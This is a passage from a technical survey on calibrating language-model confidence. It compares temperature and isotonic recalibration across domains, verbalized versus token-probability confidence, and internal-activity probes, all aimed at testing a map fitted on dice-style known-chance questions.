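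*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, by Khan and Misri (2026), shows that a single temperature can worsen calibration when a model is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. It tests Laya, a decision model of the same kind as Jev, on 1,065 synthetic items, which a language model had also labelled. On questions with 12 options, Laya's average confidence was 0.947 and its accuracy 72%. On questions with three to five options, its confidence was 0.633 and its accuracy 69%. Fitting a single temperature to all questions gave a value of 2.43, which lowered confidence in every answer, including those where it was already too low. The overall calibration error rose from 0.073 to 0.173. Separate temperatures of 4.20 and 0.75 for these two groups, along with temperatures for two smaller groups, reduced it to 0.039.

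Much of this conflict came from earlier corrections. Laya already divides its internal scores by a stored temperature before returning probabilities. That temperature was 0.5 for the 12-option questions, which sharpens the answers, and 1.76 for those with three to five options, which softens them. Multiplying by the new values gives total temperatures of 2.10 and about 1.3. Both are above 1, so Laya's uncorrected scores were too extreme in both groups. The stored temperatures suited the data they were fitted to, but on these questions they left the 12-option answers overconfident and the others underconfident.

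Khan and Misri also tested whether separate temperatures for each group work on question sets they weren't fitted on. When the temperatures were fitted and tested on items from the same sets, the average error across groups fell from 0.143 to 0.073. When they were fitted on six sets and tested on the seventh, it fell only to 0.099, and calibration got worse on two of the seven sets. One of these contained questions in 12 languages, and a single temperature had to correct for both Japanese, on which Laya was underconfident, and Arabic, on which it was overconfident. Across 33 versions of the model, the correction helped 31 in the first test and 21 in the second. A map fitted on clean text also kept 63% of its benefit under the most damaging text alteration they tried.

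A correction fitted on one domain can be too large for another, even if confidence is wrong in the same direction on both. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a harder set, GSMHard. Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% of the first and 35% of the second, but the average probability it gave to the tokens of its final answers was close to 1 on both. Its confidence was therefore too high by about 0.17 on GSM8K and 0.62 on GSMHard. The researchers corrected it with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases. The curve from GSM8K reduced the calibration error on GSMHard by 0.209, but applying the GSMHard curve to GSM8K more than doubled the error there, raising it by 0.189.

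A little arithmetic accounts for the asymmetry. Suppose confidence in a new domain is too high by b, and a borrowed correction lowers it by c. The error changes from |b| to |b − c|. The correction helps only if b has the same sign as c and is more than half as large. GSMHard needs a reduction of 0.62, so a borrowed reduction of 0.17 leaves an error of 0.45, which is an improvement. GSM8K needs only 0.17, so a borrowed reduction of 0.62 also leaves 0.45, this time in the other direction. The observed errors after transfer were about 0.41 and 0.35. (In log-odds, the same condition gives the limit on mismatched slopes for a dice map.)

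The half-size rule is only rough. Ma and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Qwen3-4B with isotonic curves, but a temperature fitted on GSMHard slightly improved that model's calibration on GSM8K. In Yeh and colleagues' data, a map fitted on TruthfulQA lowered the error on MMLU by 22% even when they measured confidence by how sure the answers sounded. The bias on that measure was 0.36 on TruthfulQA and 0.05 on MMLU, so by the rule, the map should have raised the error. Both biases are averages over five models and may hide large differences between the models.

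The rule also depends on the model staying the same. On GSM8K, applying a curve fitted on Qwen3-4B's answers to Llama-3.1-8B raised Llama's calibration error by 0.458, although both models were overconfident. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures partly to differences in how the models' scores are distributed. Each model would therefore need its own dice map, even if two models seem to err in the same way.

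### Confidence models that learn from internal activity

The corrections so far take one number and return another. A learned confidence model can use more information, such as the language model's internal activity while it answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared the two approaches without correctness labels by having each model answer a question twice and recording whether the answers agreed. One method fits an isotonic curve from token probabilities to the rate of agreement. The other first trains a small predictor on the model's internal state at the last token, then fits a curve to the predictor's output.

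The tests covered nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives their average calibration error after a change of domain, measured against correct answers.

| Change of domain | Raw token probabilities | Curve on token probabilities | Learned predictor and curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages, in mathematics | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Between two sets of mathematics problems | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
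| Between three sets of science and general knowledge questions | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The curve fitted to token probabilities cut the error from 0.102 to 0.045 when the fitting and test questions came from the same mathematics set. When the test questions came from a different mathematics set, the curve increased the error. The learned predictor transferred better, although between the two mathematics sets it was barely more accurate than the raw probabilities. Its main advantage there was that, unlike the curve, it did not increase the error.

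Agreement can replace labels only if the answers that a model repeats tend to be right. A model that repeats the same wrong answer every time will get a high confidence score. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge this, and their guarantee covers calibration to agreement, not to correctness. Their method is consistent with the impossibility proof because it makes the extra assumption that repeated answers to the unlabelled questions tend to be right.

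Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, tested a larger change of domain, from mathematics to factual questions. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on about 40,000 mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. They used the internal states and results saved from this training to train a small separate network to predict whether an answer was correct. They then applied the network to five sets of factual questions, including PopQA and WebQuestions. Its confidence estimates were better than those of the rival methods in mathematics, and its lead was wider on the factual questions. The lead could have widened because the rival methods deteriorated more, so it doesn't show that the network was as well calibrated as in mathematics.

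Neither result gives much support to a dice map. A network that reads internal activity can separate two questions for which the model states the same number, and a dice map cannot. What transfers in these studies may be a way of recognising doubtful answers, which a curve fitted to stated probabilities can't learn. (Whether some confidence signals transfer better than others is a separate question.)

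Another option is to change the model itself. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a temperature fitted on one dataset often does not suit another. They suggest that a single number may be too simple to capture how datasets differ and may also overfit the data used to choose it. Their training method rewards less concentrated predictions while preserving the model's performance on its task, and they report particular advantages outside the training domain. This too depends on the direction of the error, because spreading out the predictions helps a model that is overconfident nearly everywhere but would not help where a model is already too cautious. Jin and colleagues take such widespread overconfidence to be usual after training on human preferences.

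### Forecasts from different sources

Forecasts do not all err in the same direction. By the half-size rule, the factor of 1.73 from *AIA Forecaster* helps only if the forecasts need a factor above about 1.37. It made the forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* slightly worse, so they probably needed a factor below 1.37. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports errors in opposite directions on questions from Polymarket and DBnomics. As with Laya, a single correction would improve one group and worsen the other.

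Inverting a dice map with a slope of 0.7 makes forecasts more accurate only where the right factor is above about 1.21. That may be true of the DBnomics questions, but the Polymarket forecasts are already too extreme, and the correction would make them more so.

A few resolved questions from each source would probably improve the forecasts more reliably, as 16 local labels did for Afrin and Shihab's judges, but those questions may not stay useful for long. Khan and Misri cite a study of another decision model whose calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its data changed over time. Forecasting questions also change with events, and they can't be labeled until those events are over.

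The missing direct test could use the same resolved questions. A researcher would fit separate recalibration maps on dice, Polymarket questions and DBnomics questions, all with the same model, then try each map on held-out questions from both question sets. Brier scores would show whether the dice map improves the forecasts. To test whether it recovers the model's beliefs, the researcher would also have to ask the model to act on each forecast at several thresholds, as Smolin and Wilder did, and check whether the corrected numbers predict its choices better than the raw ones.

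## Whether verbalized and logit confidence share one distortion

Some of the maps that researchers have moved between domains take the numbers a model writes as input, and others take its token probabilities. A map fitted on one signal can correct the other only if both have the same distortion. Suppose a model's belief is 0.70. Its verbalized confidence has a reporting slope of 0.7, so it writes 0.64, while its logit confidence has a slope of 2 and comes out at 0.84. Inverting the verbalized map recovers 0.70 from 0.64 but turns 0.84 into 0.92.

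A researcher could correct for different slopes by fitting a separate map to each signal. It would be more serious if the two signals ranked the same answers differently, because no strictly increasing map changes a ranking. Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). If both signals rose steadily with a single belief, their AUROCs would be the same apart from noise and rounding. A clear difference means that at least one signal contains something besides the belief or has lost part of it.

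### What a token probability measures

Researchers derive several confidence measures from token probabilities. The most common is the probability of the answer's own tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the usual summary is their geometric mean, 0.6, which doesn't penalise long answers. Another measure is P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when it judges an answer it has already given.

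The digits of a written confidence also have probabilities. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) average over them:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

Suppose a model writes 95%, having given the tens digit a 0.7 probability of being 9 and 0.3 of being 8, and the units digit a 0.8 probability of being 5 and 0.2 of being 0. The probability-weighted average is 87 + 4, or 91%. This is approximate because the units digit's probabilities might have been different after an 8.

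Verbalized and logit confidence can be far apart. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models score texts from 0 to 100 on 14 properties, such as politeness and formality. A score counted as correct if it was close enough to the human score. The table gives the calibration error of each kind of confidence for the four open models.

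| Model | Verbalized | Answer tokens | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.459 | 0.180 | 0.597 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.540 | 0.228 | 0.357 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.425 | 0.207 | 0.693 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.478 | 0.212 | 0.513 |

The answer tokens did best in all four rows, while P(True) did worse than verbalized confidence in three. So whether "logit confidence" is better calibrated depends on which kind is measured.

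The answer tokens may also have succeeded partly by accident. A model that splits its probability between 70 and 75 gives each number less, even if both would count as correct. If the model is usually wrong, a signal that is usually low will look well calibrated whatever it measures. Recalibration results support this reading. On nine of the datasets, the three signals from Qwen2.5-7B had Brier scores between 0.261 and 0.599. After Platt scaling with 1,000 labelled items per dataset, all three scored between 0.211 and 0.215. Much of that improvement came from scaling functions that returned nearly the same number for every item, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the signals contain the same information.

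### Rolling a die and stating its odds

On known-chance tasks, the meaning of a token probability depends on the question. The table shows what to expect from a model that knows the odds of a fair die.

| Request | Quantity measured | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Roll a die | Probability of the token "6" | 1/6, if the model imitates a fair die |
| Will the die show a six? | Probability of "yes" | Near 0 if the model gives its best guess, 1/6 if it answers in proportion to the odds |
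| Is the chance of a six 1/6, 1/3 or 1/2? | Probability of the option "1/6" | Near 1 |
| State the chance of a six | Average over the written digits | About 0.17 |

A map between confidence and true chance, fitted on dice questions, needs confidence values that rise with the chance. Multiple-choice questions about odds don't provide these, since a competent model will be nearly certain of the right option whether the chance is 1/6 or 5/6. Yes-or-no questions may also fail. If a model always gives its best guess, its probability of answering yes jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the chance passes one half, which makes it hard to recover the true chance from that probability.

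Asking a model to roll a die raises a different problem. How often it answers "six" is a sampling frequency, and we have no reason to treat that as the model's confidence that a die will show a six. In Toney-Wails and Wails's study, GPT-4.1 gave the answer 4 a probability of 0.96, which describes how it simulates a roll. Calling the die fair lowered this only to 0.92. For DeepSeek-Chat, the same change raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.59, further from one in six. Both models answered "heads" every time they were asked to flip a coin, with a token probability of almost exactly 1.

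Yet both models described the correct distributions when the researchers discussed the scenarios with them. The evidence is a few example dialogues rather than a scored test, but the result is easy to believe for coins and dice. GPT-4.1 is more accurately described as a poor random number generator that can state the correct odds, even though a curve fitted to its sampled tokens would suggest that it greatly overestimates the chance of a 4.

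*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues) reports a larger comparison with ten open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions about odds, then completed texts that described the same situations but broke off just before the outcome. With two or four fair coins, most models answered the questions correctly and also gave the highest next-token probability to the most likely number of heads. When the text mentioned an earlier set of flips, the completions became much less reliable, though most models still answered the questions well.

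When a text about a fair die stopped just before the number of the face it landed on, Llama-3.3-70B gave each face a probability close to one-sixth. When the text also included a previous roll, the probabilities shifted towards or away from that face. Mondal and colleagues suggest that one could interpret next-token probabilities as a model's credence about the outcome. That interpretation is hard to maintain if an irrelevant sentence changes the probabilities while the model can still state the odds correctly.

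One of their medical examples shows how such numbers can mislead. Figures on healthcare workers imply that Sam has a 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety. Asked for the chance of anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B chose the correct option, 11%, with a token probability of 0.9996. But when it had to complete a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, it put 0.991 on "anxiety". This is a bad mistake, but the 0.991 is not an estimate of Sam's chance of anxiety. The task was to name the most likely condition, so a perfect reasoner would also have put nearly all its probability on one word, "burnout". The difference between 0.11 and 0.991 therefore doesn't measure a reporting distortion, and no dice map should include it.

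### The same answer after different prompts

On open questions about facts, the token probability of an answer can naturally be read as confidence, and researchers have compared it with verbalized confidence since at least 2022. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3's written confidence with the probability of its answer and the probability of "True". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that written confidence was better calibrated, but it estimated the model's probabilities from ten sampled answers because token probabilities weren't available. Later comparisons had conflicting results.

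*Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that part of the disagreement can come from the measurement. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets and wrote a probability with each answer. The researchers kept the answers and written probabilities fixed, and computed each answer's token probability after several different prompts. These included the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, and a prompt that contained little more than the question.

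| Signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Verbalized confidence ranked the answers better than token probability measured after the bare question, but worse than token probability measured after the original prompt. Token probability had a higher AUROC after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its calibration error was nearly the same in both cases, but usually in opposite directions. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question, usually below accuracy, and 0.732 after the original prompt, always above accuracy.

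Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability as well had a smaller effect, but it matters for inversion because it raised the average token probability from 0.663 to 0.732 while leaving the ranking nearly unchanged (AUROC was 0.759 without the request and 0.757 with it). Asking a model to write its confidence can therefore change the logit confidence that a researcher wants to compare it with.

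The study also applied recalibration maps fitted under one prompt to the other. In all 20 settings, the transferred map gave a worse Brier score than a map fitted under the prompt in use, even though the model, questions and answers stayed the same. For Platt scaling, the average penalty was 0.128 when the map moved from the original prompt to the bare question, and 0.049 in the other direction. A prompt about an urn and a prompt about an election differ in many more ways, so a map of answer-token probabilities would be unlikely to transfer between them unless the researcher controlled the format closely. Lettered options help, since the calibration shift in that format was small for four of the five models.

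Verbalized confidence also has weaknesses. When the researchers asked the models to rate answers, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. On trivia questions, replacing one correct form of an answer with the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 0.114. If the form of an answer can affect verbalized confidence more than its correctness does, verbalized confidence is a poor measure of belief in these models.

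### Crowded numbers and their digits

Written confidence also tends to cluster on a few values. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its confidence ratings were exactly 95%. Across four datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of the ratings on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much the same way.

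Averaging over the digit probabilities raised the number of distinct confidence values on each dataset from at most 12 to between 630 and 2,227. This made the confidence more useful for deciding which answers to reject. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user had to discard 39.7% of the answers with the written numbers and 28.1% with the averages.

| Signal from Qwen3-32B | Calibration error | AUROC |
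|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.235 | 0.661 |
| Average over its digits | 0.234 | 0.670 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.283 | 0.623 |

The averages are hardly better calibrated than the written numbers, as one would expect if rounding and distortion are separate problems. When the model rounds different beliefs to the same 95%, a dice map can't separate them, but the digit probabilities may partly do so. The map would still have to correct the distortion. Combining the two methods therefore seems sensible, though a preference for certain digits could also affect the averages, and the researcher would have to fit the map on averages from the dice questions too.

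Training does not easily remove the crowding. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based on the Brier score. The model's calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve. On a much harder set of problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

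The cause lies in how this kind of training works. A model learns only from the numbers it happens to produce. If it states a value with probability π, the push towards or away from that value is

π · (u − J)

where u is the expected reward for the value and J is the model's average reward. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, and states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.30 in the remaining 1%. The push towards 0.30, the correct number, is about 0.004. If it stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.106, or 25 times as strong. A proper scoring rule makes honest reports optimal, but a model that almost never tries them learns very slowly that they pay. Wang, Luo and colleagues got better results by first training the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale.

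*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that verbalized and logit confidence differ and that the gap is hard to close. Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and this stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, little better than chance. The spread of the model's probabilities over the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701. This gap is too large for a difference in slope to explain, although crowding near the maximum would explain part of it, because equal scores can't rank answers.

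Cacioli tried to train the model to state its confidence better. The model answered each training question ten times, and the share of correct answers became its target confidence. The preregistered version kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right. That left almost no examples of low confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. In an exploratory second attempt, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. The same training with shuffled targets had no effect.

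However, the trained model wrote almost only 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%, and its overall accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The result shows that a small model can learn to express much more than it normally does. But the training targets were set using an answer key, so the result doesn't show that the model was previously hiding a belief of the right size. A reporting map with two possible outputs would also be useless for inversion.

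Larger models can give much better confidence estimates in writing. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and tested 15 models at or near the frontier in early 2026. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while a person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from blind guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

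Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of the scale, and its answers were right more often when its stated confidence was higher. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always close to 25% or above 80%. So verbalized confidence does not always crowd around a few values, and most comparisons with token probabilities may make it look worse than it is because they used small models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not measure token probabilities, so it is unclear whether those would have done even better.

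On the unknowable questions, models usually stated 25%, the chance of guessing one option in four, but they were right considerably more often than that. They seem to have treated the four options as equally likely because they didn't know the answer. A map fitted on dice would miss this underconfidence, because 25% is correct for a fair four-sided die and the map would leave it unchanged.

### Directions inside the model

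If the confidence numbers a model writes lose information, that information may still be present in its internal activity. Cacioli cites evidence for this from Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). They recorded the internal activity of three families of open models under three kinds of prompt, which asked the model to answer a question, to rate its chance of answering correctly, or to do both.

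A model's activity at any layer is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar looked for one direction along which the points moved as accuracy rose, and another along which they moved as stated confidence rose. In Qwen2.5-7B, position along the accuracy direction correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one.

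Miao and Ungar infer that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from its stated confidence. The angle between the two directions doesn't establish this alone, because the signals could still rise and fall together across questions, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes. Their comparison of prompts is more worrying. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions pointed partly the same way, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response, they pointed in opposing directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. A map fitted on one kind of request may therefore fail on the other, even for the same question.

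They also showed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's activity along it changed the average stated confidence on trivia questions from 48% to 18% in one direction and to 88% in the other. This changes the report without changing the evidence, as the reporting view would predict. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also points to the reporting stage. Calibration training reduced the amount by which Llama-3-8B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy from 0.523 to 0.045, and the layer-by-layer analysis suggests that the training mainly sharpened the late step from internal states to written confidence. Such training should not work so well if the separation that Miao and Ungar found were fixed.

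The pattern extends to forecasts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its forecast would prove correct. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's written confidence. Because the probes were trained on resolved questions, their better calibration may show only that the activity contains useful information, which the model may or may not use.

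Another experiment makes the probe's link to belief more plausible. The researchers removed or inserted news sources in the prompt and measured how the forecast changed. Changes in the probe's output correlated with changes in the forecast at 0.57 and predicted their direction in 84% of cases. The written reasoning followed the removal of evidence much less closely, with a correlation of 0.22. If belief means whatever guides the model's answers, the internal signal is arguably closer to it than the model's own account of its reasoning. However, that signal is different from a token probability, so good results for probes do not show that token probabilities are equally close to belief.

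### Which signal survives a change of subject

When Yeh and colleagues applied Platt maps fitted on one question set to another, they also compared three signals: the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, and other models' ratings of how confident the answer's wording was. The table shows the average reductions in calibration error they reported.

| Signal | Map fitted on the same dataset | Map fitted on another dataset |
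|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the wording | 40% | 26% |
| Token probability | 47% | 45% |
| Agreement among answers | 51% | 44% |

Token probability lost almost none of its benefit when the dataset changed, while the wording of the answers lost about a third. On these averages, token probability did as well as agreement among answers, which Yeh and colleagues consider the most robust signal. The table can't show how well written probabilities would have done, because an answer's wording is different from a number the model writes. The errors in it were also measured after a model had rewritten the answers, a step that a dice map would not have.

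Token probabilities keep their advantage only while the measurement method stays the same. Yeh and colleagues used one procedure for all three datasets, and in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* changing the prompt made the map inaccurate even though the answers were identical. Written confidence seems less sensitive to the prompt, since *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that it hardly changed when the question prompt was reworded. Dice and elections differ in both subject and format, so a confidence measure needs to be robust to both changes.

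### The better signal for a dice map

The written probability of the event is the better choice for a map fitted on known chances. It refers to the same quantity for an urn and an election, and a model that computes the odds correctly and reports them accurately will fall on the diagonal, where stated and true probabilities are equal. The researcher should use the same wording and scale for both kinds of question, and average the possible numeric answers, weighted by their probabilities, where the service provides those. Many commercial services don't, and averaging repeated answers is a cruder substitute.

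The request should also be about the event itself. "What is the chance of a rate rise?" is closer to a dice question than "How sure are you that your answer is right?", the kind of question used in most of the studies on factual questions. A model may distort its judgments of the world differently from its judgments of its own work, and a dice map measures only the former.

Answer-token probabilities can be recalibrated well when outcomes are labelled and the prompt is fixed, and in several small models they rank answers better than written confidence does. Known chances can help with this only when the tokens name the possible states of the world and the format stays constant, as in Dixon's simulations. Dixon's method also beat printed numbers on market commentary. Even then, applying a map fitted to token probabilities to a percentage the model writes would assume that both share one distortion.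 That assumption is doubtful because the two measures differ in how well they rank answers, how much their values crowd together and how sensitive they are to the prompt.
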